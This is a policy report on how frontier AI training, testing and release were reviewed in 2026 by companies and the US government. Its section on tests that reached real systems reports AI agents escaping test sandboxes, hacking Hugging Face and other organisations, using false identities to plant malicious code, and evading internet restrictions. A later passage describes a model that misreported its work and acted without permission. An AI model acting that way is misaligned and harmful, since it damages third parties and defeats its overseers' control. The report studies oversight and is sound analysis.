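Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, high-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. The policy also called for an "affirmative case" about models that might pursue goals of their own. In it, staff had to identify the most relevant risks and explain how they had reduced them to an acceptable level.

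In August 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the original version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three companies had set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate, but said only that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote its policy so that it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. A company has some reason to want this condition if it expects less careful rivals to overtake it during a pause. But the condition makes the strictness of Anthropic's review depend on how fast its competitors move as well as how dangerous its own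 model is.

The new policy relies heavily on published risk reports. thezvi finds such reports informative and often embarrassing for the companies that write them, but doubts that any reporting rule could be hard for an unwilling company to game.

### Tests that reached real systems

A dangerous capability test has to draw out abilities that a model's safeguards normally suppress, so testers switch off the safeguards and often give the model tools, such as the ability to run code. If the model then escapes the test environment, it can do more damage than the public version.

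From 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

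Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside evaluator's test environment had been set up wrongly, which gave the models internet access. The company blamed a failure of operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

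The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately given the models internet access and told them what was forbidden. Diario TI reports that the institute found 19 forbidden actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to influence someone working on it. The institute found no evidence of resulting damage.

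Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%. Anthropic's three incidents amount to about one in 47,000 runs. These figures are not comparable, because the institute counted every forbidden action by models that already had internet access, while Anthropic counted break-ins. But they suggest that a developer should consider a whole programme of tests before approving it. If each run has a small chance *p* of causing an incident, the chance of at least one in *N* runs is about

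1 − e^(−*N*·*p*)

At one incident per 47,000 runs, a programme of 10,000 runs would have about a 19% chance of causing at least one. Incidents probably come in clusters, since one mistake in the set-up affects every run that uses it, so the set-up is worth checking before each batch.

### Who had approved the tests?

None of the published approval steps clearly covered the test set-ups. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has deployed externally, and in some cases internally. It uses test results as evidence for deployment decisions, so it doesn't require a separate decision to run the tests. The security measures it lists mainly protect OpenAI's property, such as a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), from theft.

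OpenAI and Anthropic may have had unpublished internal checks, but if so, the checks failed or were not applied consistently. After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside evaluators to verify the configuration before each test, state which actions were allowed, and monitor the model as it worked. Anthropic would have had less reason to ask for these basic precautions if every evaluator had already been taking them.

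The UK case complicates the argument for outside approval. The institute does not work for Anthropic and has no product to sell, yet it designed a test in which a model took forbidden actions. It has since promised tighter network controls and extra review of its test designs. Independence from the developer may make a reviewer more willing to refuse, but an institute that designs a test should have someone else approve the set-up.

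As in pathogen research, reviewers have to judge an experiment before anyone knows its result. They can check how the model will be contained without knowing exactly what it can do. A sensible rule would be to contain the model as if it had the greatest capabilities the test might reveal, since OpenAI treats earlier test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### What the companies stopped

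Both companies halted work after the July incidents. Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly stopped its internal ones. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, by 31 August it had resumed both and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Some training tasks stayed suspended until staff could review them by hand or improve the detection software. Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

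For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped models on its research computers from doing work that could run code or reach the internet. Staff assessed each job before letting it resume. This was much closer to requiring a permit for each activity than OpenAI's usual decisions about a whole model. The company has not published how many jobs it refused.

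The new controls did not prevent another failure. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused most training and testing of its most capable models.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

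| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations, summer | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, August | The Hugging Face attack and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI pauses most work on its most capable models, September | An agent's unauthorised internet access | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
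| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal tests | Permanent for that version |
| Anthropic delays its next model's training, November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

Three of the five decisions followed an incident. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that an internal review can work as intended, because staff found the problem through testing and the company acted before releasing the model. But that decision was about a release, so it doesn't show that anyone would have refused the training run that produced the model or the tests its developers ran on it.

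### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter approval step for training itself, in which a company would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would amount to a safety case, which California now requires from driverless car companies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have used safety cases to justify deploying a system in a particular setting.

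A safety argument is harder to write for a training run, because the model that could cause the harm does not exist yet. The developer has to argue that the containment and monitoring will work for a range of possible models, including one more capable than expected. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they may be less rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

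*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes the proposed procedure in more detail. The training team writes a case for the run, explaining how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. Someone outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, which the team must answer. The case goes to a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Once training begins, it should pause automatically if staff leave a priority alert unanswered for too long.

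The vetoes help most if the three reviewers notice different things. As before, let *v* be the share of bad proposals with a fault that is visible on paper, and let *q* now be the chance that any one reviewer catches such a fault. If the reviewers judge independently, the chance that they stop a bad run is

*d* = *v* · [1 − (1 − *q*)³]

With *q* at 50%, three reviewers catch 87.5% of the visible faults, compared with 50% for one reviewer. But if only 40% of bad proposals have a visible fault, *d* is still 35%. The three executives would probably do somewhat worse, because they share an employer and deadlines.

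The dissent report is at least as valuable as the extra vetoes, because its author can look for facts the training team left out. The guidelines also give auditors enough access to check the claims in a case, and hold the leader of a run responsible for its safety in performance reviews. Both measures should make concealment riskier. thezvi would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that a decision does not rest with one level of management. He wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it.

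OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. In its November post, it confirms that it has introduced safety cases, but there is no public record yet of a dissent report leading to changes in a run or of an executive vetoing one.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company may wait longer if its safety and security work is unsatisfactory. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

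Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse-detection software was not good enough, and had limited employees' use of one model during further testing. Scripps News reports that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the months before this recent pause, including updates to its most advanced ones.

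Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors with less and less human involvement. Earlier in November, METR had reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI.

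The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends. If a company would otherwise take 120 days to produce each generation of model, a 14-day wait would add about 12% to that time, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

A waiting period is an approval step only if someone has to make a decision at the end of it. If the model becomes available on day 15 whether or not anyone has examined it, the wait works much like silent approval. Anthropic could make the wait a real review by requiring a named official to approve this use of the model in writing, based on tests completed during the 14 days.

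### How much the refusals prove

These decisions are evidence that company reviews are not only for show, because a purely routine process would not have cancelled a finished model or moved the start of a major training run. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively, and Amodei described Anthropic's delays as costly.

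The evidence is one-sided, however, because companies choose which refusals to announce. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many tests, training runs and releases its reviewers considered, so outsiders can't calculate how often reviewers approve proposals or require changes. One cancelled release could be the only refusal among hundreds of decisions, or the most visible result of a process that often forces changes.

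Holding back may also have been less of a sacrifice than it appears. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a recent product to sell. thezvi argued at the time that Anthropic was also in a position to hold back, because its latest model gave it a clear edge. Its November delay is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it had fallen behind, and its February policy no longer promises a pause in that situation.

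A simple model shows why a company might stop too rarely even if its reviewers are honest and capable. Let *h* be the expected damage from going ahead, *a* the share of that damage the company would have to pay for, and *C* the cost of delay. A company that considers only its own losses will stop if

*a* · *h* > *C*

If going ahead would cause $500 million in expected damage, of which the company would pay 20%, and waiting would cost the company $200 million, it expects to lose only $100 million by going ahead. It therefore goes ahead, although waiting would be better for society as a whole. thezvi would similarly accept some expected damage from training if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but not if the damage could be catastrophic.

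Common rules could lower *C*, since a company loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. OpenAI has called for industry standards for this reason, and plans to set up a standards body with Google and Anthropic by early 2027. Such cooperation is legally risky, because private plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow development.

### The White House accord

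On 29 September the Trump administration signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models. Crowell & Moring describe four layers of protection that each company should have: internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, a team that makes sure those controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The accord suggests that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

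The internal controls are meant to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, the kind of failure that happened in the summer. But the accord gives nobody outside a company the power to refuse a test or a training run. The external auditor assesses whether the controls work, but the company does not need the auditor's consent to begin.

Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes plans for "employee-like access", with badges and company laptops. Anthropic has since let in METR, SecureBio and Accenture. According to thezvi, evaluators have not received the full access promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that even with full access, evaluators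 who can't stop a run remain auditors. Such evaluators could still give a company's reviewers facts that the training team had left out.

The accord also leaves its central terms undefined. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord's flexibility and the companies' freedom to choose their own auditors. But it objects that nobody has specified who decides whether controls are "robust", what happens to a company that breaks its promises, or how the agreement affects a new developer that never signed it. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to punish companies for breaking public commitments, but only after the breach.

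CNA (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed deadlines with them. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

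On this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before there is an agreed standard. That could be useful if auditors point out weak standards before the companies adopt them. But an auditor who depends on the company for future work could also end up judging its controls against standards that the companies wrote themselves. The auditors' reports would be more informative if they stated how many tests and training runs went to internal review, and how many the reviewers stopped or changed.

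## US government review of frontier models before release in 2026

The White House accord lets developers release models without anyone's consent. Yet three months earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back three. It did so without a licensing law for AI models, and while denying that developers needed its permission. Unlike many of the reviewers described so far, it was willing to stop a release. But it published so little about its reasons that outsiders can hardly tell whether it stopped the right models.

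### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to produce a framework and a classified process for benchmarking how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

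The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. If the partners then have the model for a few weeks before the public does, officials could have more than 30 days before the public release.

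Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that gave unusual help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

The May draft of the executive order allowed the government much more time, up to 90 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. One early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, describes the final version as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. It says the order seems intended to achieve, through voluntary participation, much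 the same result as mandatory approval.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that the president couldn't have created such a requirement without a statute to support it. Officials can't use this section to demand a licence, but they can still use powers they have under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

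### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June. It offered Mythos 5, a version with some cyber safeguards removed, only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to deny both models to foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic cut off all users, presumably because it had no quick way to check their nationality.

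The order hurt some of the government's own work. The NSA lost access to Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the European Union access after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days.

Nextgov links the government's concern to a report by Amazon about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how much the weakness mattered but trained a new safety filter, which it says blocks the reported problem more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze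 and approve Fable 5".

The remedy did not match the order, because the department had restricted access by nationality and the new filter works the same way for every user. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was not publicly known which changes had satisfied the department, particularly about foreign users. If the department was worried about the model's safeguards, an order aimed at foreigners would have left Americans free to misuse it. The filter would only partly address a concern about foreign access, since it limits what foreigners can do with the model but still lets them use it.

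### Could using a chatbot be an export?

The Commerce Department relied on export law, which normally governs goods and technical knowledge that leave the country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. This is formally pre-authorisation, because the company may not export until the government grants the licence. But the requirement came after Fable's release, so in practice it was closer to revocation.

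The essay finds several problems with the letter. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied to all foreign nationals. It didn't explain what military intelligence use the models would serve. The department also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on new technology essential to national security. That statute fits better, but it covers exports, and it isn't clear that answering someone's question counts as an export.

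Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. A user of Fable 5 gets answers from the model but never sees its weights or code. The department has said that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The letter therefore had a stronger legal basis for covering Anthropic's own foreign employees, at least those who worked directly with the weights, than for covering its foreign customers.

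The department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the export rules still don't treat giving a foreigner the running version as an export of this kind. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology, but the letter named the models, not their answers.

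There is also an exception for software that is already widely available, which Anthropic might have used for Fable 5. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later, so a court had very little time to examine the theory while the ban was in force.

These doubts matter for the quality of the review as well as its legality. A regulator with a clear statute has a test to apply, which the applicant can cite when it disagrees. The Commerce Department's letter set no safety standard for Anthropic to meet. The company could only propose changes and see whether officials accepted them, much like the Chinese developer that passed its review by "guessing and adjusting".

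### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its three GPT-5.6 models to the public on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Instead, it gave them to a small group of partners and told the government who the partners were. It said the government had asked it to do this. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI also said it did not want government reviews of access to become the norm.

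CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the models went on general release two days later. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a White House official rejected the "green light" description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

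This statement was legally correct for GPT-5.6. No order forbade OpenAI to release the models, so the review did not meet the definition of pre-authorisation. The statement is harder to reconcile with the case of Anthropic's model, which had needed a licence a week earlier and whose return Lutnick had described as an approval.

| Model | What the government did | Length of the restriction | Known change | Outcome |
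|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Required an export licence | 14 days until partial access, 18 until the controls ended | Access at first only for selected US organisations | Controls lifted on 30 June |
| Fable 5 | Required an export licence | 18 days | New safety filter | Public again on 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited release | 13 days | Small group of partners first | Public on 9 July, after CAISI's tests |

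The government eventually approved all of these releases, but none on the developer's original terms. Its review was more demanding than a Utah judge's review of a typical warrant, measured by the changes made. The table is weaker evidence about safety, because two of the changes concerned who could use a model and only the filter changed what the public could do with it.

### Why a voluntary request can work like an order

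The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". It argues that the export controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to other developers and that OpenAI must have noticed, but it cites no explicit threat to OpenAI. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to cooperate, and it described the limited release as the best path to wider availability.

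Still, a simple calculation shows why a developer would take such a request seriously. Suppose that agreeing delays a release by *T* days, while refusing brings a ban of *B* days with probability *p*. If each lost day costs the same, the developer does better to agree when

*p* · *B* > *T*

If the delay lasts 13 days and a ban would last 18, a developer would accept the delay only if it put the chance of a ban above 72%. But when OpenAI agreed, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks and nobody had promised an end date. A developer that feared a 90-day ban would accept the same delay even if it put the chance of a ban at just 15%. Developers are therefore more likely to comply with a request from an unpredictable regulator than from a predictable one with the same powers.

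Developers would also comply when the government's concerns were mistaken. A developer with a safe model faces the same choice between complying and risking a ban as one with a dangerous model, so its agreement shows that it fears a ban but reveals very little about the model.

### Later releases and the UK institute

The administration says it has continued to review models. In September a senior official defended testing them before allied governments could, saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. If applied consistently, the policy would cover OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all came out that month. The official did not give the length or results of any of these reviews. Astra's results would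 be especially interesting because OpenAI had placed the model in its own highest tier for hacking.

The official was explaining a request from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. The office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems first. The UK institute had tested Astra before release, but Anthropic didn't give it Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to some US organisations. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

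The request could have weakened the review of American models. Suppose CAISI has a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw and the UK institute, working independently, has a 60% chance. At least one of them would find it 80% of the time. If the British testers only had to wait, they could still add their findings before release, unless the developer released the model as soon as the US review ended.

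The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Reuters report based on a Telegraph article and carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The quick reversal is good for testing, but it also shows how little developers can rely on this year's practice when planning next year's releases.

### CAISI's capacity

Unlike the surveillance court, CAISI can examine what it reviews. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so it can see what the models can do. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington.

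CAISI has much less money than the UK institute. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer puts it at $15 million for 2026, which includes half of a two-year government loan, and says the UK institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The published safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, and none from CAISI. CAISI may have kept some findings classified, so the reports aren't a fair measure of its skill, but the public has little evidence of its work.

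CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent standards institute, took over as acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent head.

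### CAISI's independence

CAISI published reports on how models performed until the administration stopped it in June. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave the instruction for national security reasons, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, an article on the financial news site Value the Markets. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August.

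In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry or the president. Others think a small agency with the president's attention might get more money and influence.

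CAISI lacked influence in June. Transformer reports that CAISI staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the ban and that Fall was briefed on its abilities. The evaluations apparently had little effect on a decision that came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Good tests can't improve a review if decision-makers ignore them. For example, if CAISI spots 80% of dangerous models but officials act on its advice only a quarter of the time, its work stops 20% of them.

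GPT-5.6 may have been different, since its general release followed CAISI's tests, but Transformer describes CAISI's part in that decision as peripheral too. Without the test results and the officials' reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the tests determined the decision or simply took place while officials became comfortable with the release.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its early August deadline and went through it with companies the next day, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the same analyst who wrote the Center for American Progress critique, found the same on 13 October.

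The executive order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. When asked about this, a White House official said the administration would not share something with everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The secrecy leaves some practical questions open. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* asks what happens when the review period runs out. The developer can then legally release the model, because it never needed permission. But after June, a developer might reasonably wait for a sign of approval from officials even on day 31. The order also doesn't explain what qualifies an organisation as a "trusted partner". That matters commercially, because a company that gets a powerful hacking model early can repair its software before rivals can.

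The framework has a large, publicly known gap. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Some of the most capable open models come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review. But the gap also covers open models from American companies. Review before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas the government could get Fable 5 taken offline within about a day.

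### The argument for secrecy and discretion

Officials have some good reasons not to explain their decisions when a model poses a security risk. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help an attacker decide which model to use and for what. If officials published a threshold, developers would know exactly how capable a model could be without triggering a review, and they might adjust their tests until the model scored just below it. Chinese companies have a similar opportunity because they know the official pass marks and write their own test questions. Capabilities also change faster than agencies can write rules, so a fixed standard could be out of date before the first review under it ended.

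If officials believed a model already on sale could help criminals break into hospitals or banks, they should not have had to wait months for a hearing before acting. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

These arguments justify keeping the test questions, the detailed results and perhaps the threshold secret, but not the procedure. A hacker gains nothing from learning how long a review may last, who signs the decision or whether a company can appeal. The surveillance court handles cases involving spies and terrorists, yet the courts publish how many applications it grants, modifies and refuses each year, along with redacted versions of some rulings. The administration could release the same figures for frontier models without revealing how to misuse one.

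Officials also need enough expertise to use their discretion well. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had hired no experts to prepare for them. PYMNTS quotes him calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He overlooks the specialists at CAISI, but they did not make the decisions.

### The risk of favouritism

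The Center for American Progress objects that one president can now decide, without published rules, which companies may sell their best models and who gets them first. In one of its hypothetical examples, the White House names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and leaves out the Democratic one. In another, a president delays one developer's model while letting a competitor his family has invested in go ahead. Nothing suggests that either has happened, but the think tank warns that the public might never find out if it did.

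Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, raised a worry similar to the Center for American Progress's when Trump signed the order. He warned of "potential weaponization" of such powers against any company in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports.

Anthropic was already such a company. It had refused to relax its limits on some military uses of its models, and the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk", which Anthropic called retaliation. In March a federal judge blocked parts of the designation while the case continued. This dispute doesn't prove that the export controls were a punishment, and Amazon's report gives another explanation for them. But a regulator in an open dispute with an applicant needs to give its reasons even more than usual, and the Commerce Department kept its letter private until Bloomberg published it.

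The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outside expert can catch the NSA's mistakes, because the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Combining these roles is common. The FDA, for example, writes guidance on medical devices and also judges them. The NSA's case is unusual because companies and courts can't compare its decisions with a public standard. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. The agencies would still make the final decision.

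### Close scrutiny or arbitrary scrutiny?

A review can be strict without being careful. It is careful when *d*, the chance of stopping a bad application, is much higher than *f*, the chance of stopping a good one. If a reviewer holds back 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a hold multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. If the reviewer holds back 60% of both, a hold doesn't change those odds, though developers would find the reviewer very tough.

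The evidence from June and July is mixed. There were signs of close scrutiny. Officials reacted to a specific technical report about Fable 5, the company fixed the weakness, and government specialists tested GPT-5.6 before its general release. But the letter restricted people by nationality, although the reported flaw had nothing to do with nationality, and the ban cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to protect their systems. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called it "chaotic". Chatham House objects that the volatility confuses markets and allies, and adds that holding back a finished model doesn't slow development of the next one.

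Officials gave Anthropic a binding order but only made a request to OpenAI. Timing could explain the difference, because Fable 5 was already public when officials became alarmed, while OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 and could still change its plans. Both developers also ended up with restrictions of similar length. These facts weaken the case that officials acted arbitrarily, although Anthropic's dispute with the administration makes the difference look like favouritism.

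The June controls look like arbitrary scrutiny prompted by a genuine concern. The GPT-5.6 review may have been thorough, but the government has released too little information to confirm this. Both differ from routine approval, the usual complaint about pre-authorisation. They show that a reviewer can have plenty of power to refuse but no consistent way of using it.

An outside laboratory could test for that consistency without making secrets public. The government could give the laboratory's cleared experts the results for every model reviewed since June, with the developers' names removed, and ask which ones they would have held back and for how long. If their answers broadly matched what happened, the charge of favouritism would be much weaker. If they would have treated Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 the opposite way, or released both at once, the government would have to explain what else had influenced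 its decisions.

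## Proposed laws that would let a government block a model

In June the US government relied on a doubtful reading of export law to stop Anthropic's models. Two bills in the House of Representatives, and a third that Anthropic drafted, would give the government a clearer power to stop a dangerous model. None would make developers wait for permission before releasing a model.

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included a licensing regime. Congress enacted neither proposal.

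### Needing approval and being stoppable

The choice between the two systems matters most when the evidence about a model is inconclusive. Suppose officials examine 100 models. Five look clearly dangerous, 75 look clearly safe, and the evidence on the other 20 is inconclusive. If the developer has to show that a model is safe, officials refuse the 20 uncertain models as well as the five dangerous ones, a refusal rate of 25%. If the government has to show that a model is dangerous, it blocks only the five.

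If four of the 20 doubtful models are dangerous, the first system holds back 16 safe models to catch those four, while the second releases all 20. The second is better if a mistake is easy to correct, but much worse if one bad release could kill thousands of people.

Pre-authorisation also guarantees that the reviewer hears about a model before its release. Officials can stop a release only if they learn of the model in time.

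### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a safety report on it and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a government-licensed evaluator to assess their safety measures at least every six months.

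Registration under the bill is a form of notification, though it resembles a licence in that a large developer may not train or run a frontier model without it. To register, the developer only has to pay a fee and file a statement of who owns the company and whom to contact, and the bill gives officials no ground for rejecting the statement.

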